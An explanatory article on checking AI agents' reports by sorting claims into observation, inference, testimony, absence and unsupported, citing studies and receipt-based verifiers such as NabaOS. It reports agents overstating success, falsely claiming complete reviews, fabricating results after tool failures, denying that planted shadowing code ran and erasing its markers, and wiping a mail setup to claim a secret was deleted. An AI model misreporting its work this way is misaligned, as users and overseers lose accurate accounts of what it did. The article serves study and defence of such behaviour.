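# Checking what an AI agent observed and what it inferred, and who must prove it when agents disagree

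## How an agent comes to know something, and who writes it down

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task. It can search the web, run code, open files or read a mailbox, and it works step by step until it has a result to report. Most people learn what an agent did from the message it writes at the end. That message usually mixes things the agent read during the run with things it inferred, things somebody else told it and sometimes things it had no basis for, all worded in much the same way. When the message turns out to be wrong, or when two agents give contradictory accounts of the same events, someone has to work out which claims are supported. That takes some knowledge of how information reaches an agent and where copies of it are kept.

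### One turn of the loop

An agent consists of a model and the software around it, called the harness. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a stateless service that takes in text, returns text and retains nothing between calls. The harness holds the instructions, gives the model a set of tools and carries out its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains this cycle of model and tool calls in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Anthropic documents practically the same cycle for its own agents.

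Suppose a tenant asks an agent whether the landlord has answered about the lease. The harness combines its standing instructions, the list of tools and the tenant's question into a prompt. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a mailbox search for the landlord's name. The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so the harness runs the search, appends the result (the tool output) to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model may then request another tool call, such as opening one of the emails. In a long task this can happen hundreds of times. When the model produces text without a tool call, the harness shows that text to the tenant and the turn ends.

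The model keeps nothing between calls, so whatever it has learned from the mailbox is in that growing prompt, which engineers call its context. "The agent saw it" therefore means that the content arrived in a tool output, which someone can check. The closing message, however, is just more text from the model. In Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for" ends the turn whether or not the file exists, because nothing in the basic loop compares the message with the disk.

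A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the accumulated prompt with a shorter one. In an early version of Codex, the model wrote the replacement itself, as a summary. An agent that answers after such a replacement may be working from its own summary of the landlord's email, with the email no longer in its context.

The harness keeps a run record, also called a log, trace or transcript. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) reports that an observer could recover 40.7 percentage points more of a task's state from the run record than from the agent's messages to the user. The agent's own software usually writes the record, which matters when someone doubts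 it.

Even in a complete record, some entries are stronger evidence than others. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates what the software logged as it happened, what a person or a model judged afterwards, and what the agent declares about itself, and ranks the last of these lowest. For example, the software can log that the harness ran a search at 10:04. Someone has to judge whether an email supports the agent's conclusion, because an email can influence a conclusion without justifying it. The agent's written-out reasoning counts as a declaration, because the model may cite a passage it never used.

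### Five kinds of claim

Suppose the tenant's agent reports five things: the landlord wrote on Tuesday that the rent is going up to 950 euros; that is 50 euros more than now; the boiler works again; the letting agency has not written; and the agent has sent the landlord a reply. The agent has a different basis for each claim.

The new rent is an observation because the agent received the figure from its environment during the run, in the text of the email.

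The 50 euros are an inference, because no tool returned that number and the agent got it by subtracting an older figure from the new one. Inferences can also draw on background knowledge from training, such as how much notice a landlord has to give. An inference can mislead even when its arithmetic is right. Law and colleagues discuss a chatbot which reported that 31.30% of users abandoned their purchase between cart and checkout. It had correctly subtracted the 36% who reached checkout from the 67.3% who had put something in the cart, but it was unclear whether the result was a share of all South African mobile visitors, as it was, or only of those with something in the cart, for whom it would have been about 47%.

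The claim that the boiler works is testimony, meaning the agent took it from another agent, a person or a document. The agent observed an email in which the landlord says the boiler works, but no tool checked the boiler. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a memory for agents that separates observed events, attributed reports, derivations, hypotheses and the model's prior knowledge. Under its rules, an authenticated message can support an attributed report but never a direct observation. The paper raises the concern that, without such rules, an agent could read in an untrusted document that the user prefers public disclosure, lose the source in a later summary, and some sessions afterwards tell the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly."

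"The agency has not written" is an absence claim, meaning that the agent looked for something and did not find it, or holds that it does not exist. No email contains this claim, so it is only as good as the search behind it, and agents can search poorly. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents real email accounts and let twenty researchers try to break the agents for two weeks. One researcher asked an agent for all emails from a twelve-hour window and got six. When asked to cross-check, the agent returned eighteen.

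Finally, the reply to the landlord is an unsupported claim if the complete record shows no call to a sending tool and no other source for the statement. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that 6 to 26% of runs with a tool fault ended with the agent confidently asserting a specific result it had never obtained. The paper traces these cases to agents accepting faulty data on first contact, so some of the assertions probably rested on bad tool output. Under the definitions used here, those would be false observations rather than unsupported claims, and the remedy would be to question the tool instead of looking for a missing call.

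### Observed, true, honest

A tool can return a false result without reporting an error. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible but slightly wrong requests to 15 public research databases and similar services. Ten of them ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole collection, with a success status code. The worst such count was 691 times too large. Six of the 14 services where they could test this answered an oversized request with fewer records than requested and no error. An agent that passes on such a number did observe it, and reading the record of the call more closely will not expose the fault, because that record contains the same wrong number.

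A web page an agent reads may also be out of date. An agent that "opened the page" may have received a copy its vendor stored earlier, possibly for another customer. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) asked search agents for values that only rise, such as the length of a blockchain, so that each answer showed the age of the copy. OpenAI's answers were about an hour old, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven, while Google's were almost always current. Reports of failure can also be out of date. After the researchers repaired a broken page, Anthropic's service kept reporting it as broken for as long as they tested, up to about eleven hours. xAI's service reads only the first half megabyte of a page, so the agent doesn't see anything further down.

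An observation can also become outdated because the world changes after the agent has looked. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give the example of a shop whose settings file put the threshold for free shipping at 100. The agent read the file, someone lowered the threshold to 50, and the agent then answered that an order of 60 did not qualify. They call an observation stale at a given step if it is still in the agent's context but no longer matches what a fresh reading of the same source would return. In their test, the agent read an altered file, which was then restored to its original text. Without intervention, three models got 15 to 24 of 40 questions right, against 40 of 40 when nothing had changed. After a change like the shop's, agents tend to write "The threshold is 100", which is now false, rather than "The threshold was 100 when the agent read it", which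 is still true.

Agents catch some kinds of bad data more often than others. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected faults into the tools of six models and found that agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, put false but believable answers in web search results, and 14 models repeated them in their final answers 68.0% of the time on average. Without a search tool, all 14 could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the doctored results.

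So whether the agent observed something is a separate question from whether it is true. He and Yu point out that a claim without support may still be true. The agent that invented its reply to the landlord could have been right by luck, if the tenant's flatmate had sent one from the same account.

Whether the agent was honest is a third question, and the hardest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines dishonesty as stating something the system "believes" to be false, and incompetence as stating something false that the system assesses as true. It treats honesty as having no workable definition when researchers cannot see what the model assesses as true. *Telling FIBS* (2026) narrows the target to "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false, and grants that it is difficult in general to say whether a model believes something. One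 of its tests for belief is whether the model did well on training text that it could predict only by having absorbed the statement. That test may work for well-known facts, but it is not much use for the contents of somebody's mailbox.

Shapira and colleagues describe a case that shows how little a false report reveals about intent. A researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own local mail setup and announced that the secret was gone. Its owner then opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there. The agent may simply have wrongly inferred from its empty mail client that the email no longer existed, though the story doesn't quite rule out a lie.

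In the transcripts of Yang and colleagues, some models wrote the correct value in their reasoning and then gave the user the planted one without a warning. This looks worse, but it does not prove dishonesty if Wang and colleagues are right that written reasoning is a declaration and not a direct view of the computation. In most disputes it makes sense to consider honesty last, or not at all, since who is right about the email does not depend on it.

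### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Hardly any check on an agent's claim gives certainty, so it helps to have a way of saying how far a piece of evidence should move someone. The usual tool is odds. A claim with a probability of 50% has odds of 1 to 1; in general the odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio measures the evidence: how many times more probable is this piece of evidence if the claim is true than if it is false? Bayes' rule, in the form the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* gives it for forensic science, joins the two:

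odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it

Suppose two agents disagree about whether an email arrived on Tuesday, and there is no reason yet to favour either, so the odds are 1 to 1. Then someone finds evidence that would appear in 60% of cases if the email arrived on Tuesday and in 15% if it did not. The evidence is 60/15 = 4 times as likely if the email arrived that day, so the odds that it did are now 4 to 1, a probability of 4/(4+1), or 80%.

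The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the example of Marfan syndrome, which affects about one person in 15,000. An eye feature occurs in 70% of people with the syndrome and 7% of people without it, a ratio of 10. Someone with the feature still has odds of only about 1 to 1,500 of having the syndrome. For the same reason, an unlikely claim from an agent, such as that a bank has closed overnight, needs far stronger evidence than an ordinary one.

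Kraishan's figures allow a similar calculation for an agent's silence, which people routinely rely on. Agents raised no problem in 41.2% of trials with a plausible wrong value and in 73.2% of trials where all was well. As evidence of a wrong value, silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 41.2/73.2, or about 0.56. If the odds of a wrong value were 1 to 1 beforehand, silence lowers the probability from 50% to 36%, which is useful evidence but not enough to settle the question.

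### The order of work

It is best to settle a disputed claim by starting with the easiest checks. The first step is to split the report into single claims and decide which of the five kinds each one is. In the case of the undeleted secret, "I reset the mail client" and "the email no longer exists" are separate claims. The investigator then compares each claim with the tool output it should be based on, or with a receipt, a signed note from the software that ran the tool, if one exists. If the output appears to support the claim, the next step is to check who wrote the record and whether anyone could have changed it since. After that comes evidence from outside the agent's own system, such as the provider's website, where a single look settled the question about the secret. If there is no such evidence, someone can repeat the procedure to see whether it gives the same result, though the mailbox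 may have changed in the meantime. Some claims will remain unresolved after all these checks. Those require a rule about the burden of proof, which names the party that must supply the evidence and the party that loses if there is not enough of it.

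## How accurately agents report what they did and saw

The more often agents' reports are wrong, the more checking they need. Several studies published in 2026 measured the error rate by comparing what agents wrote with records of what they had done. The rates were high, though they varied greatly with the task and with what the researchers counted as an error.

### Claims to have read everything

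*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five long but feasible review jobs, such as auditing a billing service for security flaws or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The files fitted into each model's context, and each agent was asked in the prompt to explain how it had scoped its review. Eight commercial models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok-4.6, each ran in their maker's own harness, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the jobs, which left 1,140 runs.

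The researchers used the run records to determine which files each agent had read. They counted a file as read if at least one line found only in that file had reached the agent through a tool. Even by this lenient test, 67.9% of runs left at least one required file unread. A judge model then compared each report with the list of unread files. Among the incomplete runs, 52.8% of reports explicitly claimed a full review, 27.5% did not mention the gap and 19.6% admitted it. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report, meaning a false claim or an undisclosed gap, ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, but did not mention the gap in another 65.9%.

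From these counts, we can calculate how much a report that admits no gap raises the probability of a complete review. Of the 1,140 runs, 366 covered every file, so the odds of a complete review were 366 to 774, or a probability of 32%, before reading the report. An incomplete review produces a report with no admitted gap 80.4% of the time, and a complete review always does if we assume that no complete run reported a gap. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.804, or about 1.24, which raises the probability of a complete review to 37%.

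A reviewer can do good work without opening every file, so Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files to test whether falsely claiming a full review did any harm. Agents that made this claim missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

In another experiment with six of the models, requiring the agent to delegate to subagents raised coverage. But agents still did not disclose the gap in 83 to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model. The researchers made the jobs demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the 67.9% rate does not apply to everyday work.

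### Reports from ordinary programming work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, come closer to measuring how often agents misreport their work in everyday use. They sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents in public repositories. One author compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. In 162 reports (37.24%), they found at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. They did not count claims that the records could not settle, so the true share may be higher. However, the developers had volunteered to share their sessions and may not be typical.

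To see what goes wrong, they also examined 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Some claims belong to more than one category.

| What was wrong | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to a branch that the pull request did not use |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 open to-do items when the directory held ten |
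| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence without having isolated the cause |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | The agent called a new fix "deployed and healthy" after a health check on the older version |

In one case of overstated success, a user's plugin hung when the program OpenCode started. The agent rebuilt the plugin and tested it with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that OpenCode should now start normally. The user tried it and it still hung. The agent had observed only the test result, but it presented its inference about OpenCode as more or less settled. Yang, He and colleagues suggest that a faithful report would have given the test result and added that startup in OpenCode still had to be checked.

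The table can't establish that agents are mostly right about what they saw and go wrong in what they conclude from it, though that may be true. The sample contains only errors that a user noticed, and a plugin that hangs is easier to notice than a wrong count. Nobody counted the correct observations and conclusions either, so there is no error rate for each kind.

The challenged claims came from an earlier study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covered 20,574 sessions. It found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and in 22.58% of them the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. This is a share of objections, not of reports, so it does not conflict with the 37.24%. Over time, the overall rate of these episodes fell, while the share with inaccurate reports grew.

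Yang, He and colleagues also built a detector from the model GPT-6 Astra and a set of checks based on their categories. On 2,356 claims, it caught 86.98% of the unfaithful ones, and 90.93% of its alarms were correct. Given only a plain request to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 59.71%, and 78.75% of its alarms were correct. The detector raised a false alarm on about 2.2% of faithful claims, so an alarm was roughly 39 times as likely for an unfaithful claim as for a faithful one (a likelihood ratio of 87/2.2). An alarm is therefore far stronger evidence than the agent's own assurance. A claim that passed without an alarm still had about a 3% chance of being unfaithful. Some false alarms occurred because the detector was too strict. For example, it flagged a statement that an installation command had created a certain file because nobody had looked at the file afterwards, even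 though the command normally creates it.

### Events that the agent overlooked or denied

The detector compares a report with the run record, so it can't catch an event that left no trace there. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, therefore added a monitor outside the agent's environment. Python programs load ready-made code, called modules, by name. Python may search the working folder before its own library, so a file there with the same name as a genuine module can run in its place. Programmers call this module shadowing. The researchers planted such a file, which wrote a marker to the disk and then passed control to the genuine module so that the task still worked. They gave each of 15 models a routine data-processing job six times.

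The planted code ran in 62 of the 90 trials, according to both the monitor and the command history. In 46 of those 62 trials, the agent noted at some point that something was odd about the file, but only 13 final reports mentioned the problem. Three of the 13 denied that the code had run, although the logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. With only 13 reports, the 95% confidence interval for the share of denials is wide, from about 8% to 50%. In ten trials the agent also deleted or overwrote the marker, so inspecting the folder afterwards would not have shown whether the code had run.

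An agent could have inferred the absence claim "It never ran" from its own commands, without checking whether the marker existed. This would help explain the denials, because a genuine library can load the planted file even if the agent's command never names it.

Agents do much better when a tool's output indicates a problem, as Kraishan also found. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with tools that never returned a usable value. When the tool returned an explicit error, the model always reported the failure properly. When the tool returned a success status with the word "REDACTED" in place of the value, 45.3% of answers either gave a value without a warning, sometimes the placeholder itself, or invented a reason for not giving a value. The rate of such answers across all eight types of failure was 14.10%, and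 requiring the model to first state whether the retrieval had worked cut it to 0.87%.

### Why agents mix up their sources

A model's context contains its own earlier statements alongside tool outputs. The harness marks which is which, but the model can build on either, so an earlier inference can reappear several steps later as if it were established. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes a model that wrongly listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* among novels with child narrators, then copied the list into its next answer. The error did not recur when the researchers removed the model's earlier answers from the context.

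Sometimes an agent reports an invented result partly because of a fault in how the harness reads the model's output. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 failed runs of commercial models that contained no tool call. In 462 of them, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same response. The harness accepted the final answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the user received the model's guess at the result. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs under this harness and in 93.5% under another. The models tested were mostly older ones.

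An agent can also lose track of what it observed when a summary replaces a long conversation. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instruction Codex used to generate such summaries. The instruction covers progress, key decisions, constraints, next steps and critical data, but does not tell the model to separate what it saw from what it concluded. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) argues that such prose summaries erase the record of where information came from, which an agent would need to revisit its own reasoning. For example, a summary may keep the sentence "the bug is in the login module" but omit the failed test that supports it.

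Memory files carry the same loss into later sessions. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which rewrite conversations into stored facts. When given a tentative remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator, both stored her new status as a plain fact every time, while a store that kept the original wording never did.

Kwon then gave five models different versions of the false claim and had them decide on requests for access. When the claim read "Alice's clearance is admin", the models wrongly granted 81% of requests. Attributing the claim to a user changed little for four of the five. Adding "probably" cut the rate to zero for two Claude models and to between 24 and 40% for the others. In these small, constructed scenarios, the models' decisions depended on how confident the wording was and hardly at all on who had made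 the claim, so a memory that drops "probably" removes the cue that most affected those decisions.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) found that when two personal agents stored proposals the user had never accepted, they recorded 86 to 100% of them as confirmed information. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of 49 combinations of memory system and model, 48 of which kept a claim but lost the limits its source had placed on its use.

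### Asking the agent where a claim came from

One could ask the agent which parts of its report it observed and which it inferred or made up. Experiments on whether models can answer such questions have had mixed results, and most used models that are now old or small.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested six open models on pairs of words. In some pairs the researchers supplied both words, and in others the model had to invent the second. When asked about the source immediately, the models recognised their own words every time. When asked after a whole block of pairs, and without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own. They attributed the other 62% of their own words to the user. If such a model says a word came from the user, the likelihood ratio is therefore 76/62, or about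 1.2, which is very weak evidence that it did.

Recognising longer texts is not much easier. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written a given passage. Most scored below 90%, the score a model would get by always answering no if each of the ten had written a tenth of the passages. When asked to name the author, they did about as well as chance.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted foreign text into models' answers and then asked whether the models had written it. Claude Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 55 to 68%, a measure that gives equal weight to tampered and untouched text and on which chance is 50%. It never denied writing text that was its own in this test. With the most helpful prompting, it caught 95% of insertions into its reasoning. But in ordinary continuations, models almost never mentioned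 inserted text unless asked. Their answers also depended on superficial cues, such as hidden formatting tags. Some models, including Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim successful programming work as theirs than failed work, which is a problem when they have to report their own mistakes.

Evidence from inside the models is a little more favourable. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that trained chat models predict the next word with much more certainty when they continue their own text than when they continue another model's, so something inside the model distinguishes the two. But when someone asks the model outright whether a text is its own, its answer depends on a different mechanism, which becomes active only just before the answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models can compare a text with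 what they had intended to write. Neither result shows that an agent can reliably sort the claims in a long report into what it observed and what it inferred.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, asked four open models whether their answers came from a document or from training. Each document was one sentence long, and some were false. A model that read "The capital of France is Tokyo" answered "Tokyo" and, when asked, named the document as its source. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each piece in a cache and uses them for everything it writes later. After the model answered, but before asking about its source, the researchers deleted the document's part of the cache or replaced it with that of an unrelated sentence. The model still named the same source every time.

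Afendulev and colleagues then left the document unchanged and replaced the cached results for the question and answer with those from another run, which had identical wording but a different source. Every account changed to match the other run. The models had evidently relied on a trace left over from answering rather than rereading the document. The unedited accounts were mostly right in these simple cases, though the researchers do not claim that this holds in general. If agents work the same way, it matters when someone asks them for their source, because once a summary has replaced the original exchange, the text that carried the trace is gone and the agent presumably has to guess from the summary.

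### When a false report is dishonest

*Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an "honesty bug" as an explicit claim that conflicts with the model's own judgment at the time of reporting, in a situation that calls for faithful communication. A model that plays a werewolf in a party game and claims to be a villager doesn't qualify, because the game permits deception. A model that cites a non-existent book doesn't qualify either if it believes the book is real.

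In one example, an agent has to run a set of software tests and report whether all of them passed. The log contains a failed test, but the agent reports that all passed. If the model's original reasoning just before the report mentions the failure and contains no later change of mind, that is evidence of an honesty bug. If the reasoning is missing or does not address whether any test failed, the report is still false, but the verdict on honesty is "inconclusive", because the agent may have misread the log or a summary may have dropped the failed test.

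Inconclusive verdicts are likely to be common, because evidence of the model's judgment is hard to get. Some commercial services release none of the model's reasoning or only a summary, which Xiao and colleagues do not accept as direct evidence. Even the original reasoning helps only if we assume it reflects what the model judged to be true. They mention a model that tried to upload data to an outside address while its reasoning described answering without tools. An investigator can ask the model follow-up questions instead, but its answers may reflect a judgment it formed later.

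The definition also excludes omissions, so the 213 runs in which Smyth and colleagues found an undisclosed gap but no false claim contain no honesty bug on that point, however misleading the reports were. Sethi and colleagues call their 14.10% "dishonest", but they compared the answers with the tool's output, not with the model's judgment, so many of those cases would be inconclusive too. The cases of the three agents that denied running the planted code would also be inconclusive, unless their reasoning just before the report shows that they knew it had run. An agent that recognised the danger early on may have believed that it had avoided it.

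## Sorting each claim by its source and checking it against tool output

An investigator often can't tell whether a false report was dishonest, but can usually find out whether the agent's tools returned anything that supports it. Software can do part of this checking, and several systems published in 2026 try to.

### Splitting a report into claims

One sentence can contain several claims with different sources. *CREDENCE* (2026), a method for automatically splitting text into claims, requires each claim to contain one proposition, make sense on its own and not repeat another. In its example, a text about Albert Einstein yields the claim "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921." Nobody can check that without knowing who "he" is, so the program replaces "he" with his name. Phrases like "the fix" in agents' reports need the same repair, since an agent may have produced three fixes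 and tested only one.

The rules in *TriQua* (2026) turn a reported opinion such as "Critics described the movie as thrilling" into the claim that critics expressed a positive view, which can be checked whether or not the film is any good. Similarly, "the landlord says the boiler works" should become two claims, an observation that the email says this and the landlord's testimony that the boiler works.

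Automatic splitting is fairly reliable. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a method for fact-checking answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 split passages checked by hand. Five of these were slight changes of meaning, and correcting the faulty splits hardly affected the scores.

A bigger danger is that the pieces lose their connection to each other. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) tested a rigid scheme that divides a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and looks for evidence on each part separately. On FEVER, a standard fact-checking test, this reduced the accuracy of the model Gemma2-9B from 88.7% to 61.1%. Splitting can fail when the evidence supports each part but not the whole claim. For example, an agent may report that the tests passed on the new version. The record contains a passed test and a new version, but the test ran on the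 old one. Having the models compare the evidence with the full claim again recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) likewise found that splitting a claim helps if each piece has its own matching evidence and a reliable label, but can do harm otherwise. So it is best to keep the original sentence next to its pieces and check the whole sentence again at the end.

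### A correct observation with a wrong conclusion

In one test, a browser agent had to log in to a practice website. It typed a username and password and clicked the login button. The page then showed a "Logout" link, and the agent correctly took this to mean the login had worked. But it then clicked the link and logged itself out. The page went back to showing "Login", and the agent reported that the "Login" link indicated a successful login.

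This report contains three claims:

- There is a "Login" link on the page. This is an observation, and it is true.
- A "Login" link means that the login worked. The agent drew this from background knowledge, and it is false, because websites show that link to visitors who are not logged in.
- The agent is logged in. This is an inference from the other two claims. It had been true one step earlier, but was false when the agent reported it.

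A program that only searches the last page for a "Login" link would find it and pass the report. To find the error, someone has to check whether the conclusion follows from what the agent saw.

Yang, He and colleagues describe the same thing happening in programming. An agent ran a linter, a program that looks for likely mistakes in code, but kept only a summary line, which gave the number of files checked and ended with "No fixes applied." It then told the user that the code was clean. The line shows that the linter finished and changed nothing, but the linter could still have found mistakes, which would have been listed in the output the agent filtered out.

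Other claims have no observation behind them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports with their session logs. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log contained only twelve actions that read files or searched the test files, and none that ran a test. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to a remote repository when it had only checked the status of its local copy. These cases are easier to settle than the login because an investigator only has to confirm that a certain kind of tool call is missing from the log.

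### The categories of NabaOS

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) presents NabaOS, a system that sorts an agent's claims by source and checks them while the user waits. Its categories come from Nyaya, a school of Indian philosophy that began developing a theory of valid sources of knowledge around the 2nd century CE. Nyaya recognised perception, inference, comparison and testimony, and later thinkers added knowledge from absence. Basu applies these categories to agents and adds one for claims without evidence.

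| Category | What the claim rests on | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (*pratyaksha*) | Direct tool output | Compare the claim with the receipt |
| Inference (*anumana*) | A conclusion from tool output | Check that the premises are in the receipt |
| Comparison (*upamana*) | An analogy or comparison | Check that the comparison is valid |
| Testimony (*shabda*) | An outside source | Check that the agent fetched the source |
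| Absence (*abhava*) | A search without results | Check that the tool returned nothing |
| Ungrounded | No evidence | None; flag the claim |

These are the five kinds of claim in the tenant's report about the landlord, plus comparison, which can count as a form of inference. Basu does not explain how the software would test whether a comparison is valid, and the NabaOS benchmark has no comparison errors.

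"Alice sent you 3 emails" is perception if an email search returned that number. "Alice seems worried about the deadline" is an inference. A checker with only the labels "verified" and "unverified" handles the inference badly, because no email states it, yet it may be a sensible reading of what Alice wrote. Labeling it "inference" lets users decide how much to rely on it.

A claim can pass most of these tests and still be false. If an agent cites Reuters for a forecast of rising interest rates, the test for testimony confirms that the agent opened a Reuters page, but not that the forecast is on it or that rates will rise. A search for a misspelled name passes the test for absence because it returns nothing. The agent that logged itself out would pass the test for inference because its premise, the "Login" link, was there.

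### What a receipt contains

Because the harness carries out the tool calls, it can write a receipt for each one without involving the model. Basu's example is a receipt for an email search, with these fields:

- **Identifier.** A unique number that the model has to cite when it bases a claim on this call.
- **Tool name.** Here, "email_search".
- **Input hash.** A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. The same data always produce the same hash, and in practice any change produces a different one. This hash is computed from the search terms.
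- **Output hash.** The fingerprint of everything the tool returned.
- **Result count.** The search found 3 emails.
- **Facts.** Details that the harness extracts by fixed rules, which differ from tool to tool. In this case they are the sender, Alice, and the subject, "Deadline update".
- **Time and duration.** When the call took place and how long it took, here 150 milliseconds.
- **Signature.** A code computed from other fields and a secret key that the model never receives.

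Nobody can reconstruct an email from its hash, so if a dispute is about something outside the extracted facts, such as a sentence in the middle of the email, the investigator needs the stored output itself. The investigator can then use the hash to confirm that the stored output is the same as what the tool returned.

Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the published formula covers only the identifier, the tool name, the two hashes and the time. Under that formula, anyone who can edit the stored receipts could change the count from 3 to 5, or replace the extracted facts, without invalidating the signature. An investigator who has the original output could recount the emails and notice the change, but signing every field would be simpler.

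The same key creates and checks signatures, so even a signature over every field would convince only people who trust whoever holds the key. The harness also writes the receipts, so they are only as reliable as the harness.

The receipt also lacks a field for whether the call succeeded. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes receipts with one field for whether the tool ran and another for whether it reported success. A separate program between the agent and its tools writes these receipts and distinguishes a normal result from an error reported by the tool, a request rejected before the tool ran and a crash halfway through. In a test with ten calls of each type, it classified all 40 correctly. A claim like "I sent the reply" needs a receipt for a successful call, not just an attempt. The receipts also contain the call's arguments in readable form, so a receipt for deleting one file can't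 support a claim to have deleted another.

### One claim from request to verdict

NabaOS processes a request in six stages. Suppose a user asks for messages from Alice (stage 1). The harness runs the email search, finds three messages and writes the receipt (stage 2). It then gives the model the user's request, the raw output and the receipt's identifier, but not the key or the rest of the receipt. It also instructs the model to label each factual claim with its source (stage 3).

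Suppose the model answers that Alice sent five emails, labels this as direct tool output and cites the identifier (stage 4). The checking software looks up the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the five emails in the answer with the result count of three (stage 5). This shows that the model reported the wrong number from a real call. If the model had cited an identifier that doesn't exist, the lookup would have failed and shown that the call was invented.

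The user then receives the answer with a trust level for each claim or paragraph, such as "Fully Verified", "Partial" or "Unreliable" (stage 6). The settings determine what happens after a contradiction. Basu suggests that a financial trading agent should block the answer, while an ordinary assistant could deliver it with a warning.

This procedure requires control over the tools. When an agent runs elsewhere and delivers only its results, NabaOS has no receipts for the intermediate steps. It instead fetches the cited web pages again, repeats calculations, looks for impossible dates and, for important claims, consults a second source. These checks add 200 to 500 milliseconds, compared with less than 15 for receipts.

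### The benchmark

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 synthetic scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. In 1,200 of them the response contained a deliberately inserted error, and the other 600 were clean. NabaOS detected 91% of the errors and raised a false alarm on 4% of the clean responses.

The alternatives did worse. Asking the model twice and flagging any differences caught 45% of the errors, with false alarms on 12% of clean responses. Measuring each claim's similarity to the tool output's text caught 52%, with 18% false alarms. Fixed text patterns caught 35%, with 8% false alarms. A small classifier trained on features of the response caught 68%, with 10% false alarms.

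| Inserted error | NabaOS | Classifier | Asking twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 65% | 38% |
| "Nothing found" despite results | 91.3% | 60% | 35% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% | 68% | 41% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% | 71% | 52% |
| Inference stated as fact | 82.3% | 72% | 55% |
| Source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% | 58% | 48% |

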